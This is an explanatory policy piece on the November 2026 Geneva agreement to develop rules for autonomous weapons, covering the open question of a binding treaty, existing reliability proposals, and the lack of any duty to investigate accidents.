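No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, according to "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, but the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, either country could block a treaty there.

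Earlier Geneva drafts dealt with reliability in general terms, calling for legal reviews, testing, training and a responsible chain of command. Some delegations also wanted weapons to be predictable and "traceable", the closest the talks have come to a duty to keep logs. The ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. None of the main proposals sets a maximum failure rate, lists what a weapon must record or creates an independent body to investigate accidents.

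A nonbinding declaration launched by the United States in 2023 and endorsed by more than 50 states is more specific on some of these points. It calls for testing throughout a system's life and documentation that defence staff can audit, but doesn't provide for accident investigations.

States must already investigate suspected war crimes. If a drone kills a farmer because dust disrupted its tracker, officials may see no sign of a crime and not open a war crimes investigation. A rule requiring an investigation after any unintended attack, whatever the suspected cause, would cover that case.
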